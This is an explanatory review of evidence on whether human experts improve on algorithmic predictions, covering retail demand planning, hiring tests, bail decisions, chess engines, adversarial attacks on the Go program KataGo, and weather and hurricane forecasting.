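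The study also found that a product's price, freshness and discount strongly influenced how often planners changed its forecast. The system can receive these facts as easily as a planner can. A planner may well have good reasons to watch expensive products closely, but a high price does not indicate whether the forecast is too high or too low.

Planners also react to a system's past mistakes. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarizes two laboratory experiments and a field study of about 575,000 observations at a multinational retailer that was moving to an AI system. Managers made larger changes when the AI performed poorly, and reacted more strongly to its errors than to those of traditional models. Larger changes can help if the errors repeat, but a large miss last week doesn't by itself show which way next week's forecast will miss.

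People sometimes improve on automated forecasts. In a field experiment with machine-learning demand forecasts in retail, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, 2023) found that people's changes helped most when forecasts were long-range and uncertainty was low. One possible reason is that managers know about plans not yet reflected in the data and can judge their effects better when sales are steady.

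*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment in which people's adjustments to the inputs raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone. The effect depended on a product's profit margin, its stage in its life cycle and the size of its supplier. The gain in profit could come from more accurate forecasts or from a better sense of which errors are expensive.

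### Hiring tests and the selective-labels problem

A bakery learns how many loaves it sold whether or not the planner changed the model's forecast, so it can compare both the model's forecast and the planner's with actual sales. The sales record is incomplete if the bread ran out, because nobody counts the customers who left without any. In hiring and bail, the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. An employer learns how long a worker stays only if it hires them, and a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if the judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

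Overrides are hard to score when they prevent the outcome from being observed. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant and the judge detains them. Nobody will know whether the defendant would have come back to court. The judge gets no feedback on mistaken detentions, and may come to believe that every detention prevented a crime. Dropping the people with missing outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because the judge chose whom to detain, perhaps for reasons that aren't in the records.

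*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Workers in such jobs often leave quickly, so the main measure of success was how long a hire stayed. Hires stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test.

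Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-scoring applicant while a higher-scoring one was available, such as a yellow ahead of a green. Among managers with similar groups of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If they had made exceptions because they noticed something in interviews, their hires should have been better.

Comparing whole groups of hires avoids having to guess how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, provided the groups of applicants were similar. The researchers also looked at green applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired later. These workers stayed longer than the yellows hired ahead of them. If anything, this comparison favors the manager, because these were the greens the manager had liked least at first. The researchers also found no evidence of higher output per hour,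 which might have justified accepting shorter stays.

The study shows that managers' exceptions did harm on average. Some managers may still have learned something useful from an interview, since many bad exceptions could outweigh a few good ones.

### Bail judges

A judge in a bail hearing decides whether an accused person goes free before trial. Many American courts give judges an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new offense. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether judges who override the algorithm's recommendations do better than the algorithm alone.

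They dealt with selective labels by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Judges therefore get similar defendants, but some release many more than others do. The invented figures below show how this helps.

| Judge | Released, out of 100 | Share of those released who commit misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10% |
| B | 80 | 12% |
| C | 90 | 14% |
| Projection | 100 | 16% |

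The misconduct rate rises by 2 points for every 10 extra people released. Extending this trend suggests that about 16 of every 100 defendants would commit misconduct if a judge released everyone. Judge B released 80 people, of whom 9.6 on average committed misconduct, so about 6.4 of the 20 people detained would have too. That is 32%, which means judge B detained riskier people than average.

But an algorithm that detained 20 people might have picked even riskier ones. Researchers can estimate the average risk at each level of the algorithm's score in the same way, then calculate the misconduct rate expected if the court had released the 80 people with the lowest scores. If that comes to 10%, judge B's 12% is worse than the algorithm's result at the same release rate. The comparison uses the same release rate because a judge could always cut misconduct by detaining more people. The method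 assumes that the line continues beyond the most lenient judge, which is a weaker assumption in a court where even that judge detains many people.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that these better judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

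An average over all judges would have hidden this minority. These judges improved on the algorithm's predictions, although most of their colleagues would have done better to follow it. A court could give the better judges more freedom after checking that their records were not just luck. Judges may also care about things other than misconduct, such as whether a defendant will lose their job in detention, so the results show only that most judges' overrides predicted misconduct less accurately than the algorithm did.

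### When private information pays

Private information is most likely to improve predictions when it is strong, rare and recognizable. A strong fact shifts the expected outcome a long way, and the possible reduction in squared error grows with the square of that shift. This helps explain why the planners' small changes were mostly not worth the time, even when they went in the right direction.

Overrides also have to be rare to improve accuracy, because an accurate system makes few errors. If it gets 10% of its yes-or-no answers wrong, a person who overrides 20% of them can at best match its accuracy, by correcting every error and making just as many new ones. Planners also tend to lose their advantage on common exceptions. Once a retailer sees that promotions and hot weather regularly cause errors in its forecasts, it can add them to the model's data, as the European retailer had already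 done. Planners can then add knowledge only about events too unusual to have left a pattern in the records, such as a flood at a supplier's warehouse.

Making sure that the expert can recognize an exception is the hardest part. A broken leg is easy to see and its effect on going to the cinema is obvious, but most of what a judge or manager notices about a person is more ambiguous. Fildes and Goodwin recommend that companies record the reason for every change to a forecast and study the large errors afterwards. In their survey of 149 forecasters, mostly American, 69% said that their companies recorded the reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Without these records, a planner can't learn which reasons tend to be right.

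Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians might outperform formulas if they overrode them less often, though nobody had tested this properly. The bail study makes the idea more plausible, since its best judges' overrides did improve accuracy, but it didn't test whether the same judges do better when they override less.

Companies and courts could also ask experts for the missing fact instead of a new prediction. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) note that reviews of this research have found that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a decision. A manager could record that the street will close on Tuesday and use a formula to calculate how many fewer loaves to bake, if there have been enough closures to estimate their effect. For the first closure, the manager's guess may be the best estimate available.

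## Chess and Go: human corrections to a stronger player

In a board game, a person and a program see the same position, and the rules define success exactly. A chess player has no extra information, such as a shop manager's knowledge that the street will close, so anyone who improves on a program's move must have understood the position better. This makes games the most likely place to find instrumental efficiency, meaning that nobody can think of a better move than the one the program picks.

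### Chess players with engines

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he promoted called Advanced Chess, which let both players consult a computer during the game. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let people enter with any mix of players and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The usual explanation is that they were good at running several chess programs (engines) at once and deciding which lines to examine further. If so, they improved the play of engines much stronger than themselves.

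Correspondence chess gives a longer record of what people add to engine play. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players use engines, and players in its 32nd world championship final had 50 days for every 10 moves. According to the Correspondence Chess League of America, 75% of games in the 25th final were draws. This rose to 93% in the 30th final, then fell to 89% in the 31st and 87.5% in the 32nd, which ended in October 2022.

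The last of these figures makes the players look less evenly matched than they were. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on Chess.com, 17 of the 136 games had a winner, and one player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of them. A commenter in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of Bock's losses with the engine Stockfish and found the final positions even, so he may have lost for reasons unrelated to the moves. Without his games, 116 of 120 were draws. The champion, Jon Edwards, won 2 games, drew 14 and took the title on tie-breaks. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article in the ICGA Journal, he recalls winning a 1996 event with nine more wins than losses, when the engines on sale were too weak to matter much.

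Draws become more common as players make fewer mistakes. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) points out that 75% of the games in Wilhelm Steinitz's 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. A final with 97% draws therefore suggests that almost nobody found winning moves that the opponent's engine couldn't defend against. The draw rate doesn't measure how much the players contributed, because no engine took part without a human, and games would also be drawn if people on both sides were still preventing a few engine mistakes. A better test would enter an unaided engine in the final and see whether it lost more often than the players who used engines.

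### When a strange move is a mistake

Yudkowsky's Arbital article gives a rule for interpreting a chess engine's unexpected moves. An ordinary player should conclude that the engine is about to do very well or that the move they expected was worse than they thought, not that the engine likes to move its pawn. But Yudkowsky also wrote that chess programs were not yet so advanced that people could assume every apparent mistake was secretly clever. A strong player's claim to have found a better move was therefore worth considering.

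In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards was asked, in effect, whether the best computers had simply won the 32nd final. He said no, because although engines had checked his new opening ideas and long-term maneuvers, he had thought of and directed them himself. He thinks engines fall short in long-term planning when the pawn structure is fixed, especially as the opening turns into the middlegame.

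Edwards's main example is his 119-move game against a player named Osipov, which he describes in a passage quoted in the TalkChess forum thread *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*. To make progress, he had to force Osipov to advance a pawn one square before 50 moves passed without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. He did it in 38 moves, with a sequence that he says "no computer would consider or find". But he never found a win afterwards. An engine that gave the plan no value might therefore have been right, and the person who introduced the quotation wondered how engines would evaluate the analysis in five years.

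Fortresses are a natural test of Edwards's view. A fortress is a position in which the side with fewer pieces has arranged them so that the other side can't break in. A strong player can sometimes see that the other side will never make progress. An engine searches move by move, and if none of the lines it examines ends in a draw, it may keep reporting a large advantage. Anyone who recognizes the fortress can then predict that the engine's evaluation is too high.

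This would be a failure of epistemic efficiency, but not necessarily a bad move. Once the fortress exists, every sensible move leads to a draw, so the misjudgment doesn't affect the result. It matters earlier, if the engine trades pieces to reach a position that it wrongly scores as winning. A fair test would therefore start a few moves before the fortress forms and check whether a strong player who overrides the engine gets better results than the engine alone.

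For an ordinary player, Yudkowsky's rule is safer in 2026 than when he wrote it, because engines have kept improving. The correspondence results suggest that strong players can add little to an engine's play in normal positions. Edwards's account is a reason to keep listening to strong players about locked positions, though it is one player's report of his own success with engines from several years ago.

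### The best human player against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

Ten years later, in July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, a publicly available program created by David Wu. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin won 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the handicap's value at about 18 points and KataGo's time limit at 20 seconds a move. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026)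 reports that Shin said before the match that nobody could currently beat an AI in an even game. Afterwards he said he still wasn't confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

The AI analysis also overestimated Shin's chances in a way that people could predict. At the start of the third game, it put his chance of winning at 99% because of the handicap. If he had a 99% chance in every game, he would have only about a 3% chance of losing at least one of three, but he lost the first. Before the match, many experts had said that even one win would be a success. They knew that Shin would make human mistakes, whereas programs like KataGo learn to estimate who would win if the program played both sides. Three games are too few to measure how far off the estimate was.

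Shin thought that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A move that sets a tired opponent a hard problem might win more games than the best move against another KataGo. A human adviser who knew the opponent could therefore be useful even in a game where both sides see the whole board.

### The circular pattern

The clearest human advantage over Go programs comes from a kind of position that the programs misjudge. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no access to its internal settings.

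The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early by passing when the scoring rules favored the adversary. It won 99.9% of games, but only against a version that did not look ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained another adversary against the protected version of KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

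KataGo, a Go program, looks ahead by examining possible continuations, and each step of this search is called a visit. With 4,096 visits per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than any human, KataGo lost 97% of games against an adversarial program. With 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs can beat the adversarial program, which wins by steering KataGo into one kind of mistake and otherwise plays poorly.

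Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Wang and colleagues report that he also won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He beat that bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

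In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu explains KataGo's weakness with groups of stones that form a ring. A group is safe from capture if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, because the stones around it can be cut off from one another. But in a ring, the stones can stay connected the long way round, so two eyes that look false can both be real. KataGo's network learned mostly from its own games, where rings are very rare, and it applies what works for ordinary groups. Beginners make the same mistake but usually understand the exception after a short explanation.

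Pelrine saw the same stones as KataGo and knew that its estimate was too high in positions he could identify, so KataGo fails even the same-information version of efficiency. A novice can follow the explanation of rings, but KataGo cannot use it during a game, so Yudkowsky's argument for efficiency doesn't apply to KataGo.

Someone who follows Yudkowsky's rule for odd moves would also have been misled in these games, because KataGo's failure to rescue the ring really was a mistake. The rule is still good advice for a player who doesn't know the pattern. In a forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer says people first noticed the weakness around 2020 or 2021. Pelrine won by learning to produce the pattern reliably, which had required an automated search for ways to beat the program.

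### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, the KataGo project began using hand-made positions that contained rings as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when the researchers trained it further against the repaired program, it learned a slightly different version of the attack and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers then trained a new adversary against each repair or continued training an old one.

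| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring positions in training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These adversaries all used rings, but of different shapes. The researchers say people find the variations easy to handle, but the programs' defenses against one did not reliably work against another. Another adversary used a different method to beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. It induced KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from winning them back. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

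The repairs did make attacks harder. One newly trained adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The December 2023 network lost only 27% of games to its adversary at 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The site includes a game in which Pelrine beat that network by hand, but KataGo was limited to one visit per move, far below its full strength.

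In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two kinds of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In 720 games that started from positions already containing rings, the original adversary beat a conventional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. The mixed network is clearly better at reading rings, but the researchers did not train a new adversary against it, and earlier repairs also looked strong until someone trained a new adversary against them. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was still vulnerable, so they suspect the cause is self-play training, in which the program meets only opponents that make the same misjudgments.

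KataGo now has a transformer version. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says in *Transformers are here* that this version misreads complicated fights less often, but that doesn't show how it would do against a new adversary. David Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways for hand-made examples to cover.

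### Typical and worst cases

The value of knowing about rings depends on how often they come up. Suppose, for illustration, that KataGo loses one ordinary game in 10,000 because of a ring. An expert who prevented all of these losses would raise its win rate by 0.01 percentage points. An expert who also lost one game in 1,000 through mistaken overrides would do ten times as much harm as good. Against an opponent who steers every game towards a ring, the same expert could save most of the games.

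A test of overrides on ordinary games would therefore correctly show that experts add nothing in those games, but it would not show that they can predict a whole class of blunders. Tseng and colleagues separate average-case from worst-case performance for this reason. Worst-case performance matters most when somebody gains from the system's mistakes, as an opponent does in Go.

People can also be useful partners in rare positions. Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, is a full-board fight in which more than a dozen stones look ready for capture, but capturing them too soon loses. David Wu says ordinary Go programs are hopeless at it. He trained a version of KataGo on this one position for a week, and it found new moves. Volunteers then continued the training for months and used their own analysis to look for flaws in its answers. For a time, he says,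 people and program together were a little better than either alone.

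## Weather and hurricanes: the shrinking gain from human forecasters

Weather services have compared experts with their own computer guidance for decades. They keep old forecasts, and a thermometer shows the outcome within days whatever the forecaster decided. Researchers therefore don't face the missing outcomes that make bail decisions hard to score. Forecasters can also have information the models lack, because they look at radar, satellite pictures and aircraft measurements newer than the data the models started from.

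### How a forecast is made

A forecast usually begins with a physics-based model, which predicts the weather by solving the equations that govern the atmosphere, starting from its current state. Newer AI models start from the same kind of data but make predictions using relationships learned from decades of past weather. Forecasters often run a model many times with small variations to produce a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, which shows how uncertain the outcome is.

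The next step is post-processing. A model averages the weather over large areas, so its forecasts for a town in a cold valley may be too warm every clear night. The standard remedy is model output statistics (MOS), which uses past cases to estimate how the model's output relates statistically to the weather at a particular place, then applies that relationship to new output. Two National Weather Service meteorologists, Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry, introduced the term in 1972, according to Mount Washington Observatory's *KMWN MOS Verification* (2024).

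A simpler method keeps a running estimate of each model's bias. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, give the formula that this US forecasting center used for temperatures:

B_new = (1 − w) × B_past + w × B_current

B_current is the latest forecast's error, B_past is the previous estimate of the bias, and w is 2%. The computer subtracts B_new from the next forecast. If a model has long been 3 degrees too warm, the correction removes almost all of that bias. But if a fresh snowfall makes the model 5 degrees too warm, the correction reaches only about 0.9 degrees after ten days. A forecaster who sees the snow could fix the error on the first morning.

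The third step combines several models into a consensus. If one model is 3 degrees too warm and another is 2 degrees too cold, their average is only half a degree too warm. The Weather Service's main consensus for everyday weather is the National Blend of Models. The Blend corrects each model using its recent errors, then gives more weight to the models that have recently done better (NOAA, 2026).

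Finally, a forecaster reviews this guidance, makes changes and issues the official forecast. That forecast should be compared with the best automatic guidance available at about the same time. Comparing it with a raw model would credit the forecaster with corrections that a formula can make. A forecaster who writes eight hours after a model's output appears may also be more accurate only because of newer data.

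### Everyday temperature and rain

Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, compared official forecasts for 30 US cities with MOS forecasts from four models and with a consensus that averaged the four. The forecasts covered July to early November 2003 and extended up to 48 hours ahead. The table gives the mean absolute error in degrees Fahrenheit.

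| Forecast | Official | Consensus of four MOS | Best single MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First daytime high | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.39 |
| First overnight low | 2.26 | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| Second daytime high | 2.51 | 2.52 | 2.90 |
| Second overnight low | 2.60 | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| All together | 2.35 | 2.29 | 2.56 |

Overall, the forecasters' error was 8% smaller than that of the best single MOS but about 3% larger than that of the consensus, a plain average of the four. The consensus also forecast the chance of rain better, with a Brier score of 0.090 against the forecasters' 0.094. Its temperature error was smaller even on days when the temperature differed by at least 10°F from the day before, when one might expect forecasters to do best (3.48°F against 3.64°F).

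The consensus forecasts of the first daytime high were slightly too cool in summer and slightly too warm in autumn. The official forecasts erred in the same directions but by less, so the forecasters had apparently noticed the bias and corrected part of it. They also did best against the consensus on the first daytime high. A running bias correction could have removed some of the same error without a forecaster. The study covered only four months, mostly in the warm season, when temperatures are easier to predict.

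Novak and colleagues studied many years of forecasts from the Weather Prediction Center. For rain they used the threat score, which is the number of places where heavy rain was both forecast and observed, divided by the number where it was forecast, observed or both. For an inch of rain in the first day, the forecasters' threat score was 20% to 40% better than those of two American models over two decades, and 5% to 15% better than that of the European Centre's model from 2008 to 2012. But in 2012 the forecasters did no better than an automatic product that combined several models and corrected their biases, even though it came out about an hour before their deadline. Results were similar for extreme rain of 3 inches in a day, where other researchers had suggested that people would be most useful.

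Whether forecasters beat the models on temperature depends on the baseline. In 2012 the forecasters' predictions of daily highs were significantly more accurate than those of all the raw international models, including the European ensemble. After bias correction, however, the average of that ensemble was significantly more accurate than the forecasters for days 5 to 7.

Forecasters' gains over MOS from the main American model, by contrast, had recently been growing. From 2007 to 2012, their early forecasts of daily highs had errors 4% to 5% smaller than those of a MOS run that came out four hours later. Novak and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Forecasters got a tool for weighting different models in 2004, and by 2008 they could rely on receiving the European forecasts. This MOS used only one American model, so some of the forecasters' apparent gain may have come from the European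 model.

Large changes helped most, as they did for the sales planners in the British supply-chain study. When forecasters changed a MOS temperature by at least 8°F, they usually moved it in the right direction, and their error was about 15% smaller than that of MOS. Their more common small changes cut the error by about 5%. Novak and colleagues treat the large changes as evidence that forecasters can recognize unusual situations, but they compared them only with MOS, not with the best guidance. They also describe forecasters removing a faulty model from the consensus, such as one showing a nonexistent tropical cyclone. Such overrides are useful because statistical corrections need repeated errors to learn from.

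Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth compared the National Blend with the official forecasts issued by local offices from July to October 2016, using measurements from 1,319 weather stations and a gridded map of observed conditions. At the stations, the Blend's second version was about as accurate as the official forecasts for temperature, and the average errors for wind speed were also comparable. Against the map, the Blend's temperature forecasts appeared more accurate than the official ones. But the Blend corrects its biases using that same map, whereas the official forecasts did equally well against the map and the stations, so the Blend's apparent lead may partly reflect the choice of reference data.

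### The 2025 hurricane season

Every six hours, the National Hurricane Center in Miami forecasts the position of a storm's center and the strength of its winds at intervals up to 120 hours ahead. Franklin (2006) reported in *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* that the official track forecasts for 2005 consistently beat the physics-based models and much of the consensus guidance, though one consensus was the most accurate track guidance in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

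In 2025 the Center used AI models in its operations for the first time. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, compare the official forecast with the average of a Google DeepMind ensemble, which the Center labels GDMI. They also score HCCA, a corrected consensus that weights several models by past performance and tries to remove their biases. This table gives the average distance between the storm's forecast and actual positions in nautical miles (about 1.85 km each).

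| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: GDMI | Atlantic: HCCA | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: GDMI | E. Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
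| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

The next table gives the average error in maximum wind speed, in knots (nautical miles per hour).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: GDMI | Atlantic: HCCA | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: GDMI | E. Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
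| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

GDMI's Atlantic track errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official forecast's from 24 to 72 hours ahead, a lead that Cangialosi and colleagues call slight. In the eastern Pacific, they were 27% smaller at 96 hours and 22% smaller at 120 hours. At 72 hours, GDMI was the only one of the 12 models and consensus aids compared that had a smaller track error than the official forecast in either ocean. Forecasters' wind speed errors were smaller than GDMI's at every lead time in the eastern Pacific and about the same in the Atlantic.

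The comparison includes only guidance that could reach forecasters before their deadline. A new model run often finishes too late, so the Center takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position. But the Center says that some AI models weren't consistently available on time in 2025, and GDMI missed the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. The figures for 120 hours ahead come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 eastern Pacific forecasts. Successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share their errors, so these forecasts provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated forecasts would.

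The Center normally measures skill against CLIPER5, a simple formula that predicts a storm's track from its current motion and the behavior of past storms. Against CLIPER5, the official 48-hour Atlantic track forecasts had a skill of 74%. Against HCCA, the same forecasts would have a skill of 6%, and against GDMI, minus 19%. Some critics argue that forecasters should be judged against a consensus. Cangialosi and colleagues defend CLIPER5 because its errors show how difficult a season was. From 1990 to 2009, those errors explained 67% of the variation in the Center's annual average error at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. This makes CLIPER5 useful for comparing one year with another, but skill measured against it doesn't show how much forecasters add to modern guidance.

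A National Weather Service interview, *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), encourages the public to focus on the official forecast, which it describes as "surpassing any individual model forecast" in skill and consistency. From 2023 to 2025, the track results for the older models fit that claim. The best of them in the Atlantic, the European Centre's, had about 5% less skill than the official forecast. But in 2025, GDMI's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones at most lead times in both oceans. Hogsett also said that judging a new model takes a long time, which was a fair point after one season.

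### Rapid intensification

Forecasters had their clearest advantage over the guidance when storms strengthened quickly. The Center defines rapid intensification as an increase in maximum winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It scores forecasts of these episodes with the critical success index, the same ratio as the threat score. If forecasters predict ten episodes, six of which happen, and miss four others, the index is 6 / (6 + 4 + 4), or about 0.43.

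For storms that intensified rapidly from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had a higher index than the models in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, and caught a larger share of the episodes. In the Atlantic, their wind errors were also smaller than the models' at nearly every lead time when rapid intensification was happening or forecast. In the eastern Pacific, they were among the best up to 36 hours ahead, but some consensus aids and regional hurricane models did better after that, though the samples were small. GDMI was available only in 2025, so these results mostly show the forecasters' advantage over older guidance.

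Forecasters may do well here because they have fresher information about the storm. Dan Brown, who runs the Center's hurricane specialists' operations, argues in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure. The Center's forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in effect, and Cangialosi and colleagues think this is because aircraft and other instruments collect more data then. But those measurements also go into the models, so the pattern doesn't show how much forecasters gain from reading them directly.

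Forecasters still miss many episodes, and their long-range errors have a predictable direction. In the eastern Pacific, official wind forecasts for 120 hours ahead were too low by an average of 5.6 knots from 2020 to 2024 and 5.7 knots in 2025. Raising every forecast by about 5 knots might still be a poor remedy, because a few badly underestimated storms inflate the average error. The typical error was smaller, and the correction would make some good forecasts worse.

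### The 2026 season

GDMI's lead in 2025 could have been luck, like the excellent records of the investors Fama described, but the 2026 season tested it on new storms. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the Florida hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports preliminary figures from Franklin, now a former branch chief at the Center. Up to 6 September, GDMI had smaller track errors than every other publicly available model and the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. For wind speed, it was only about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA was the most accurate.

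Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reported in mid-October that GDMI's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Most of the data come from the Pacific, though. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) lists 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific and 10 in the Atlantic, only one of which became a hurricane.

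That hurricane was Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. The main physics-based models had predicted a weaker, slower storm that would land farther west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi. DeepMind's model came closest on the landfall location and, three days ahead, predicted the time to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late. These results come from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded in June 2026 after leaving the Center. HurriLab compared models with each other, not with the official forecast, so Isaias is evidence that AI guidance has improved but provides little evidence of what forecasters added to it.

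In August 2026 *Nature* published a paper on DeepMind's cyclone model. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts of track, wind speed and the extent of strong winds were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The comparison was again with other models. Franklin, Hogsett, Cangialosi and Martinez, who measured the model's performance at the Center, were among the paper's co-authors, so they had also worked with its developers on evaluating it.

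Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about tracks. Chalumeau and Renard (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that DeepMind's model gave better probability forecasts of storm positions than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated, but that its wind forecasts and ensemble spread still had weaknesses. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark, tested several AI models on storms from 2023. The models forecast tracks well but needed post-processing or special training to produce realistic wind speeds. Local 10 reports that the European Centre's AI model was especially poor at forecasting wind speeds in the 2025 season.

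Brown says the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its track and wind consensus aids in 2026. In 2025 forecasters could look at the model's forecast while these aids left it out, so part of the official forecast's lead over the consensus may have come from the model. From 2026, forecasters have to contribute something beyond the model's forecast to beat an aid that includes it.

### A blend of many models

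Brown says specialists make the official hurricane forecast by using experience and judgment to decide which models best capture a given storm, and then blending them. Because the official forecast isn't an edited version of GDMI, the gap between the two doesn't measure the effect of forecasters' overrides.

Suppose three models place a storm 10, 50 and 60 miles too far east, so their plain average is 40 miles off. A forecaster who trusts the first model more and gives it double weight is 32.5 miles off. That is 7.5 miles better than the average but 22.5 miles worse than the best model, though nobody knew in advance which model would be best.

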